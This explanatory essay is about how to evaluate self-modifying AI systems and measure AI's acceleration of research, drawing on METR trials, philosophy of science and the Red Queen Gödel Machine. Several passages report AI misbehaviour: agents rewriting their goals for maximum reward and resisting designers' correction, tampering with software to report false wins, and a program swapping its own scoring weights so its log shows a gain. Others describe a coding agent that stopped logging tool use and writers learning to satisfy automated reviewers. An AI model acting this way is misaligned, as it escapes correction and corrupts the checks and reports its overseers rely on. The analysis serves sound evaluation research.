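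A small calculation suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose the unexplained shift could have been any whole number from 1 to 100 arcseconds. A theory with an adjustable number can match whatever astronomers find, so the match is no evidence for it. A false theory with nothing to adjust would match by luck only 1% of the time. If a theory with nothing to adjust had a 1% chance of being true beforehand, and would certainly match if true, a match raises its chance to about 50%, whether the measurement came first or last. But someone who tries 50 false theories of this kind has a 39% chance of finding at least one that matches, and could publish only that one.

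So the date matters as a clue to whether the fact shaped the theory. An evaluator who watched the candidate being built might not need that clue, but someone judging a large language model usually does, because the training data may include accounts of any past event. Asking the model to forecast events that haven't happened yet removes the doubt.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Observation can also test what effect a system has when people use it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) tested whether AI tools helped programmers finish their ordinary work sooner. They recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they already planned to do, and the researchers randomly chose which of them could be done with AI.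 If the developers had chosen, they might have used AI mostly on easy tasks, which would have taken less time even if AI didn't help.

The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The result applies to a few experts using early-2025 tools on large projects they knew well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards. The gap between belief and measurement probably applies more widely, since these experts had just done the work and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

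### Why the second trial was harder to read

METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study, tasks now took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect in either group.

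By then many developers disliked working without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven some people away.

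Holding back tasks from a trial can hide much of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of ten hours each, and AI halves the time on 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If she withholds 30 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will cover 700 hours of work and show a saving of 100 hours, or 14%.

There is some sign of this in the data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

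One remedy is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight working hours to make a program that trains a language model run faster. The researchers randomly gave each person one of two Claude models from Anthropic, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Participants could no longer hold back tasks, and nobody had to work without AI. But the pilot covers only one task, with an easily measured result, and it can't show how either model compares with no AI.

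None of these trials can show whether faster work leads to more finished products. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes research at MIT and the Wharton School on more than 100,000 developers. When developers used agents that edit code alongside them, lines of code rose 741%, proposed changes 65% and software releases only 20%. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a similar pattern in a Harvard study of more than 700 companies. Lines of code rose 30% after companies introduced agents, but the rate at which they completed planned tasks and features didn't change significantly, and proposed changes took 49% longer to get through review. An evaluator who counted only lines of code would have seen a large improvement in both studies.

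### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies have the same difficulty when they measure how much their models speed up research. A company whose models help build the next ones is a self-modified system, if the system includes both the staff and the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* separates research inputs, process and outputs, which helps sort the figures that companies published in 2026.

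Much of the published evidence is about inputs and process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if each line is as good as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The studies of software releases give reason to doubt that each line is as good as before, or at least that output grows as fast as the amount of code.

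In September, Anthropic added an index of how far Claude has automated the company's research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work was at AL5.

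IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records from July. Claude studied how people and models had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. The two copies of Claude may well make the same errors, so people should check a random sample of the ratings.

Five days after the index came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Its system card, which reports the model's test results, reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card estimated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.5 or more.

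The two findings are compatible because the index measures how people and Claude divide the work, while the system card is about how fast the models improve. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI assistance also halved the time for the remaining 74%, research would go about 2.7 times as fast. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for training runs to finish, the pace may hardly change. A company could also double its pace while Claude led none of the work, if Claude helped people finish every task in half the time.

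### Outsiders look at the same company

METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the estimate very uncertain and thinks the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one.

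The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. It changes with the data and the method, as figures from Infobae, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) show:

| Source of the estimate | Speed relative to before |
|---|---:|
| Anthropic's index, with unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
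| Same index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity | about 12 |

The last row instead reports informal polls in which staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated how much more they got done than they would have without AI. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them and partly because one person's speed isn't the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and its own research on how poorly people judge AI's effect on their productivity. The developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged that effect by about 39 percentage points.

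METR's estimate of roughly 2 covers acceleration from all causes, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the system card, which concerned only acceleration due to AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. METR also had data on models that Anthropic finished training after the card came out.

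A threshold can make a small difference look large. In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how METR worked out from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The estimate is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

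OpenAI's results similarly depend on the measure. Between March and October, its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports that the agents' daily working time per researcher rose elevenfold, from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 such days. But on OpenAI's version of a general capability index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 1.17 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024. That ratio is only a rough guide because the periods and methods differ. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which would affect the success rates.

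None of these measures comes from a controlled trial. Nobody can rerun Anthropic's last year without Claude, so any estimate of AI's contribution depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but acknowledges that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much more useful the models have become. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its capability index.

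Outsiders can't easily check METR's judgment either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this by saying the details could help others go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, and says that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to pin down.

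### Reading the instrument

Observations can be wrong, and deciding whether to trust one takes some theory. The astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse used three telescopes. Two gave deflections of 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds, close to Einstein's 1.75, while the third gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian 0.87. The third telescope's images were blurred, and the astronomers blamed the Sun's heat for distorting the mirror that fed light into it. They gave its result little weight, though someone who favoured Newton might have argued for keeping it.

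The decision has held up well. When researchers remeasured the third telescope's plates with better equipment in 1979, they got 1.55, and radio measurements have since confirmed Einstein's value to well within 0.1%. The astronomers' reason didn't depend on which theory of gravity was right, because a warped mirror blurs stars under either theory. Evaluators can ask for the same independence. If an update changes both a program and the software that records its results, as when a coding agent stopped logging its use of tools, they should measure the results with an instrument the update didn't change.

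A failed prediction also doesn't show which assumption was wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that nobody tests a hypothesis in isolation. If a theory $T$ and the assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ together imply some observation, and the observation doesn't occur, then at least one of them is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. Uranus and Mercury both strayed from the paths that Newton's theory predicted. The error for Uranus was the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, while for Mercury it was the theory itself. In 2011 physicists in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, contradicting relativity. The neutrinos appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early mainly because of a loosely connected cable.

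Suppose a sorting program replaces its sorting routine and predicts that tonight's run will take four minutes, but it takes nine. The new routine may be slow, but the disk may also be failing, or there may be twice as many lists as usual. Running the old routine on the same lists and the same machine helps to tell these causes apart. If it also takes more than twice as long as usual, the new routine is probably not the cause.

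### Late answers and changing conditions

Outcomes can arrive too late to guide a decision. Suppose one version's Brier score is better than another's by 0.01 on average, and the daily difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.1. The lead would take about 400 days to reach twice its standard error. A system that modifies itself every week will have changed more than 50 times by then. The evaluator can test the versions on events that happen sooner, but skill at forecasting tomorrow's weather may not carry over to next season's.

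Conditions change during an evaluation, so both versions have to run over the same period, with cases assigned to them at random. These precautions weren't enough in METR's second trial, because AI tools had changed which tasks developers were willing to do by hand. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as models improve.

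A forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose a hospital program gives a patient a 90% chance of getting worse overnight. The nurses watch her closely, treat her early, and she recovers. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1, even though it may have saved her life. An evaluator who selects versions by Brier score could therefore choose one whose warnings nobody acts on. A forecast can also make itself come true, as when a program predicts that a job will take four minutes, finishes in two, and waits two more to match its prediction. Anthropic's automation index could also affect what it measures, because the company publishes it partly to inform decisions about the pace of AI development, and a coordinated slowdown would change the index.

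Keeping forecasts sealed until the outcome is known avoids this, but then the nurses can't use them. The hospital could instead assign the old and new programs to wards at random, let the staff act on the warnings as usual, and count how many patients get worse in each group.

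## When the system has also changed its own standards

Counting how many patients get worse settles the hospital's question only if everyone agrees that this is the right thing to count. A self-modifying system may change what counts as well. Suppose a warning program scores its own versions out of 10 on two qualities, catching patients who are getting worse and avoiding false alarms. The old version gives these qualities weights of 0.7 and 0.3. While rewriting itself, the program swaps the weights:

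| | Catching patients | Avoiding false alarms | Score by old weights | Score by new weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old version | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| New version | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| A third version | 8 | 9 | 8.3 | 8.7 |

Each version scores higher than the other under its own weights. The program's log would show a rise from 6.8 to 7.8, but those scores use different criteria, as when the sorting program edited its tests. If the old version put all its weight on catching patients, its score would rise from 6.8 to 8 without any change to its warnings.

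The third version is easy to judge. It is at least as good as the old one on both qualities, so it is at least as good overall, however the two are weighted.

The evaluator doesn't need exact weights for the other two. If catching patients has weight $w$, the old version scores $4 + 4w$ and the new one $9 - 4w$, so the old version is better only if $w$ is above 0.625. Someone still has to decide whether $w$ should be above or below that value.

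### The evaluative lock

Koch calls the general difficulty the *evaluative lock*. Whatever selects a new criterion is also acting as a criterion. If the evaluator uses the old criterion to approve the new one, the new one rests on the old one's authority. If the evaluator uses a different criterion, the evaluator has to state what it is and how it relates to the old one. Using the new criterion to approve itself doesn't help, because the warning program could justify all sorts of weights that way. This is the problem of the criterion again, for a system that is about to replace a criterion it already has.

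Koch describes three ways in which a criterion can change. A system's surroundings may gradually alter the criterion without anyone deciding to change it. A person may commit to an experience knowing that it will change what they care about in ways they can't predict. An artificial system may try out a change on a copy of itself and judge the result from its earlier point of view. Local evaluative closure still applies in each case, so any guarantee holds only relative to whatever stays fixed during the judgment, and the evaluator has to choose what that is.

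### Judging by the old standard

The most cautious choice is the standard that applied before the change. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions pursue them too. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when this argument holds.

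Their example is a chess program that earns rewards for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with a function that always returns the maximum score of 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it values the future. Suppose good play earns 0.5 per step on average, random play earns 0.05, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Playing well forever is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

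- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the goal it will have by then. With the new goal every step scores 1, so the future is worth 10 and the agent makes the change.
- An *ignorant* agent judges by its present goal but assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now. It gets 5 either way, so it is indifferent and may damage itself by accident.
- A *realistic* agent judges by its present goal and also predicts how its changed self would play. If it would play at random from the next step on, the future is worth only 0.95, so the agent leaves its goal alone.

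The realistic agent's value for a future is

$$V_t = E\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\right]$$

where $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step $k$, $\gamma$ is the discount (0.9 in the example), and the changed agent chooses the later actions. The goal $u_t$ stays the same throughout the sum, even if the agent would have a different goal by step $k$.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing the best actions by its original goal, every version it turns itself into will too. It can still rewrite its code, for example to run faster. The proof assumes the agent knows what each modification would do. It also doesn't cover tampering, such as a chess-playing agent changing the chess software to report a win that never happened.

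The drawback is that the agent protects a bad goal just as firmly. If the designers specified the goal wrongly and try to correct it, the agent will resist. If they meant the goal to develop as the agent learned more, the agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original goal, which makes sense only if that goal captures what people want. An evaluator has much more reason to insist on an old standard if people wrote it carefully and tested it for years than if somebody wrote it hastily.

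### Requiring improvement by both standards

A gate could instead accept a candidate only if it beats the incumbent by both the old standard and the new one. This is less strict than requiring the candidate to be at least as good on every quality. A warning program that scores 7 and 8 catches slightly fewer patients than the old version, but its total is higher under the old weights (7.3 to 6.8) and the new ones (7.7 to 5.2). It is also higher under any weights in between, because both programs' totals change in a straight line as the weights shift.

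The rule doesn't settle whether the version that scores 5 and 9 is an improvement, because it is better by one standard and worse by the other. In practice the current version then stays in place, which is the same result as using the old standard alone. Such cases become more common as people add standards. If a new version is equally likely to be better or worse by each of five unrelated standards, it has only a 1 in 32 chance of being better by all five.

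The rule can also accept a series of changes that together make the program worse by its original standard. Suppose the program has adopted the version that scores 7 and 8, along with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. It now proposes a version that scores 5 and 10, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The proposal wins by 8.5 to 7.7 on the current weights and by 9.5 to 7.9 on the proposed ones, so the gate accepts it. Both changes have now passed the current and proposed standards of their round, but the new version scores 6.5 by the original weights, down from the 6.8 the program started with. The evaluator can prevent this by keeping the original standard in every comparison, but then the gate will fail to give a verdict even more often.

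### Answers that a new theory loses

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought scientists face a similar conflict when they choose between theories. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that rival theories often differ on which problems matter and what counts as solving them. He later listed five qualities that scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Two scientists can agree on this list and still choose different theories because they weigh the qualities differently. For example, Copernicus's astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's in some respects, but it was no more accurate at first and it conflicted with the physics of the time.

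Kuhn also pointed out that a new theory may fail to explain something that the old one explained. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that metals, unlike their ores, contain phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escapes when things burn. This explained why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do. Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry explained burning by oxygen instead and treated metals as elements, which left their resemblance unexplained. Chemists adopted his theory anyway, partly because it accounted for the weight that metals gain when they burn. Physicists explained the resemblance only in the twentieth century, through the way electrons move in metals.

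Lavoisier's theory did not answer every question that the theory it replaced had answered. Chemists were right to accept this loss, but counting the new theory's successes would not have revealed it. An evaluator can look for such losses by listing what the old system does well and checking whether the modified system still does each of those things well, including those that the new standard no longer rewards.

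### Revising one piece at a time

In *Science and Values* (1984), the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that a science's theories, methods and aims usually change at different times, so scientists can judge a change in one by what they still share in the others. He read Kuhn as saying that scientists replace all three at once, and thought this made changes of standard look more sweeping than they usually are.

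One of his examples is drug testing. Researchers once compared patients who took a drug with patients who didn't. When they learned that people often feel better because they expect to, they began giving the untreated group a dummy pill. When they learned that doctors' expectations matter too, they also stopped telling doctors which pill each patient received. The method changed twice, but the aim of finding out which drugs work stayed the same. Anyone who had used the old method for that purpose had a reason to accept the new one.

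Laudan thought that scientists could criticise aims as well, for example by showing that an aim is unattainable or that it conflicts with the theories they accept. Many eighteenth-century scientists claimed to avoid hypotheses about things nobody could observe, while using theories of electricity and heat that depended on invisible fluids. Eventually scientists gave up the restriction and kept this kind of theory.

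The same approach may settle the dispute about the warning program. The two versions give different weight to catching patients and avoiding false alarms, but both are meant to get patients treated in time. Suppose the old version identifies 80 of every 100 patients who are getting worse, but gives so many false alarms that nurses respond to only half its warnings, so 40 patients get treated. If the new version identifies only 50 but nurses respond to 90% of its warnings, 45 do. The new version is better by the shared aim, and the hospital can find this out without first agreeing on the weights.

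This works only if the two sides share something relevant. If one version aims to save lives and the other to shorten hospital stays, data on how nurses respond to warnings won't decide between the aims. The philosopher John Worrall made a more general objection to Laudan, arguing that if every principle is open to revision, no fixed standard remains by which the whole series counts as progress. The warning program that passed two tests and ended up at 6.5 shows why this is a worry even when each revision looks reasonable.

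### Which view explains the other's failures?

Another approach is to ask how well each view accounts for the other. *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (MacIntyre, 2012; first published in 1977) starts with ordinary people whose beliefs suddenly fail them, such as a man who thought his employers valued him highly and is then fired. MacIntyre argues that the man needs a new account of events that explains both why his old belief was reasonable and how it misled him so badly. MacIntyre applies this to science in reply to Kuhn, arguing that scientists can compare theories with different standards because a later theory may make sense of an earlier one's troubles.

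The philosopher Charles Taylor turned this into a test of the transition between two views. Physicists in the Aristotelian tradition believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they looked for something that kept pushing a cannonball after it left the cannon. They never found a convincing answer. According to the theory of inertia, a moving object needs no push to keep moving, which explains both why the cannonball keeps going and why the search for a mover failed. The Aristotelians had no comparable explanation for the successes of the new physics.

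Taylor argued that the test can work even when the two sides disagree about what science is for. In much of the older tradition, understanding the world included finding one's proper place in it. Galileo's successors counted the ability to predict and control things as understanding. Taylor thought neither side could have won before anyone had results. But the older view implied that people who tinkered to get practical effects would never discover much that was exact or general. When such people did make exact and general discoveries, defenders of the older view had to explain why and couldn't, while the new science faced no equivalent problem.

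The hospital can apply the same test to its warning program. If its staff had long wondered why a program that found so many patients didn't get more of them treated, on the new view the reason is that nurses had learned to ignore the warnings. Anyone who still prefers the old weights would have to explain why a program that finds fewer patients gets more of them treated.

The main weakness of this test is that explanations are easy to make up. A conspiracy theorist can explain why critics disagree by claiming they are part of it. A language model can write a fluent account of its predecessor's mistakes whether or not the predecessor made any. The evaluator should therefore derive a prediction from the account and check it. If false alarms caused the problem, nurses should respond more slowly after a run of them, and the hospital can look for this in records that nobody used to design either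 version.

A view that passes is better than the rival it replaced, but it may still be wrong. MacIntyre accepted that it might later face its own crisis.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes software that changes its own evaluators under controlled conditions. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system keeps an archive of agents that edit their own code, but the editable code also includes evaluators, such as a reviewer that accepts or rejects the papers another agent writes.

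The search runs in periods called epochs:

1. The system freezes one evaluator, which judges all the agents' work until the epoch ends.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces edited evaluators and tests them on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with answers from outside the system.
3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best result on the anchor takes over. The old one stays if there is a tie.
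4. If the evaluator has changed, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one.

The fourth step keeps the system from mixing scores that mean different things. An agent's score may drop sharply at the start of an epoch even though the agent has not changed.

The system compares evaluators using a cautious estimate of each one's accuracy, which penalises small samples. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 anchor examples gets 0.64, while one that is right on 80 of 100 gets more than 0.7. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the true accuracy on the anchor, a replacement can be at most $2\eta$ less accurate than the evaluator it replaces.

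Iacob and colleagues compared this system with a similar search whose evaluators never changed:

| Task | Outside check on the evaluator | Fixed evaluators | Evolving evaluators |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSWE programming tasks | Patches that passed or failed tests | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot programming tasks | Accepted and rejected code changes | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Writing scientific papers | Real decisions to accept or reject papers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
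| Writing Olympiad-level proofs | Grades given by people | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 |

In both programming experiments, the agents also had to pass ordinary software tests that the system could not change, so the measure is good, but the gains are small. The two agents solved 23 and 21 of the 28 held-out tasks on DeepSWE, and 119 and 116 of the 166 tasks on Polyglot. Even if the better agent solved every task the other did, a sign test would give a $p$ of 0.5 for DeepSWE and 0.25 for Polyglot.

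Better reviewing is also an unlikely cause of the DeepSWE gain. The system replaced its code reviewer 11 times, and the reviewer's score on the anchor eventually rose from 0.03 to 0.48. But the best coding agent appeared after only three replacements, when the reviewers still accepted nearly every patch, including those that failed the tests. The final reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but also only 35% of passing ones. The coding agent may have benefited in another way, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected either code it shared with the reviewer or both agents' separate code.

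For papers, the percentages are acceptance rates from a panel of four automated reviewers, one of which came from the same run as the winning writer. Without that reviewer, the rate still rises from about 26% to 44%. All four reviewers preferred the new writer to the old one, but their acceptance rates for the new writer's papers ranged from 5% to 86%. No human experts judged the papers, so the result shows only that the writer became better at satisfying automated reviewers, including some it hadn't trained with.

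The panel mattered more for proofs. The evolved prover seemed to beat a human-designed one, 4.33 points to 4.07. Without the grader that had evolved alongside it, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed one 4.08. The evolved prover still beat the one from the fixed search, which scored 3.60, but with only 20 problems, all these differences are uncertain.

A control run with a fixed reviewer showed why it made sense to let the evaluators change. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although it was right on only 78% of the anchor, so the writer's acceptance rate could not rise any further.

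The researchers also changed the standard themselves. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted papers written by AI 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as papers written by people. In the evolving search, they therefore collected AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates, but it agreed with 80% of the real decisions on held-out papers, versus 84% for an earlier reviewer from the same run. It was therefore better by the new standard despite being worse by the old one. The new standard is also flawed, because it treats every paper in that collection as one to reject, even if some were good.

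The system doesn't escape Koch's evaluative lock, because it changes its evaluators only according to a fixed anchor. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that even a good anchor limits the evaluators to the judgments it contains, and that the conference decisions and human grades they used are imperfect. If conferences had undervalued some kind of paper, the system would tend to promote reviewers that undervalued it too, and someone would have to read the rejected papers to find out.

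## Reaching a verdict from several standards

An evaluator who tests a candidate in several ways often gets conflicting results. The evaluator can accept the candidate, reject it, or keep the incumbent for now and test further. The choice depends on how likely the candidate is to be an improvement and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### What one pass is worth

Suppose 20% of a system's proposed changes are real improvements, and a test passes 80% of these and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 proposed changes, 200 are improvements, and 160 of them pass. Of the other 800, 80 pass. A change that passes therefore has a 160/240, or 67%, chance of being an improvement.

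A second test that is just as good and makes its errors independently would pass 128 of the 160 improvements that passed the first and 8 of the 80 others, so a candidate that passes both has a 128/136, or 94%, chance of being an improvement. If the second test instead repeats the first one's errors, it passes the same 240 candidates and the probability stays at 67%.

The calculation is shorter in odds. A pass is eight times as likely for an improvement as for anything else (0.8/0.1), so each independent pass multiplies the odds by 8:

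$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 8 \times 8 = 16$$

Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 94%. Failing a test multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, so a candidate that passes one test and fails the other has a 31% chance of being an improvement.

To decide whether 67% or 94% is enough, let $A$ be the cost of a false acceptance and $R$ the cost of a false rejection. Accepting has the lower expected cost when the probability $P$ of an improvement satisfies

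$$P > \frac{A}{A+R}$$

Suppose a false acceptance does nine units of harm and a false rejection does one. The threshold for accepting a candidate is then a 90% chance that it is an improvement, and only candidates that pass both independent tests reach it. Accepting every candidate that passes the first test would do 80 × 9 + 40 = 760 units of harm per 1,000 proposals. Although that test is fairly good, using it alone would be worse than never changing the system, which would do only 200 units. Requiring both tests would do 8 × 9 + 72 = 144.

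The result also depends on the starting figure of 20%. Kohavi (2022) lists the share of tested changes that succeeded at several internet companies, from 33% at Microsoft to 10% at Booking.com and Netflix and 8% in Airbnb's search. Starting from 8%, two independent passes raise the probability to only 85%. An evaluator can estimate the starting figure for a particular system from its earlier proposals.

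### Is the second test independent?

Most pairs of tests fall somewhere between independent and identical. Of the 80 non-improvements that passed the first test, an independent second test would pass 8. To reach the 90% threshold, the second test can pass at most 14 of them, assuming it still passes 80% of the improvements. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often the second test passes non-improvements that the first test passed. One way to find out is to save changes that passed the first test but later proved not to be improvements, and run the second test on them.

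The best-known experiment on independence dates from 1986. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, which means running several separately written programs and using the majority's output. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it among themselves. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

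The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from the two universities shared failures. For example, four students assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of the problem might be harder, so that different people made the same mistakes there. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

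A second program was still useful. The published counts imply that a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a random pair failed together on about 13. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together on fewer than one. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton that also found useful gains without independence. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other programs.

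### Robust results and results that only look robust

The philosopher William Wimsatt studied the same problem in science. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), he calls a result robust if several at least partly independent methods lead to it. He recommends finding out which methods agree, under what conditions, and why they disagree elsewhere.

He argues for using several methods by comparing a chain of steps with parallel lines of support. If a conclusion depends on $m$ steps, each with an independent probability $p$ of being wrong, all the steps hold with probability $(1-p)^m$. If it has $m$ independent lines of support, each with probability $p$ of failing, they all fail with probability $p^m$. For example, a guarantee about a program may depend on the specification, the proof checker, the compiler and the processor. If each has an independent 2% chance of a serious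 fault, the chain holds only about 92% of the time. Three independent lines of support that each fail 20% of the time all fail together less than 1% of the time.

Wimsatt also shows how scientists can mistake shared errors for robustness. Biologists had built many mathematical models of group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups as well as on individuals. Nearly all the models predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Michael Wade tested it on flour beetles and found it strong enough to overcome selection on individuals. He then examined twelve of the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that each made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of them, including models by biologists sympathetic to the idea.

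*Derivational Robustness and Independence* explains that if models that differ in one assumption agree on a result, the result doesn't depend on that assumption. It may still depend on a false assumption that all the models share.

Panels of AI judges have the same weakness. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their votes carry roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

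independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven model families on questions that 100 people had also answered. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of that quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

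*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that three leading models from different companies made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, because strong and weak models rarely made the same errors. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, so adding an independent test may not improve a verdict if the test isn't accurate enough.

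Using different authors, data and methods makes tests more likely to be independent but doesn't guarantee it. The evaluator should also ask how each test could pass a bad candidate. A benchmark and a reworded copy use the same underlying tasks, so both may pass a candidate that has memorised the answers, whereas a trial on new work probably won't. Schupbach's later account of robustness similarly holds that the most useful next test is one that can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of this account.

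### What each standard contributes

The four external standards differ enough that their errors often differ too:

| Standard | Question it answers | Typical false acceptance | Typical false rejection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
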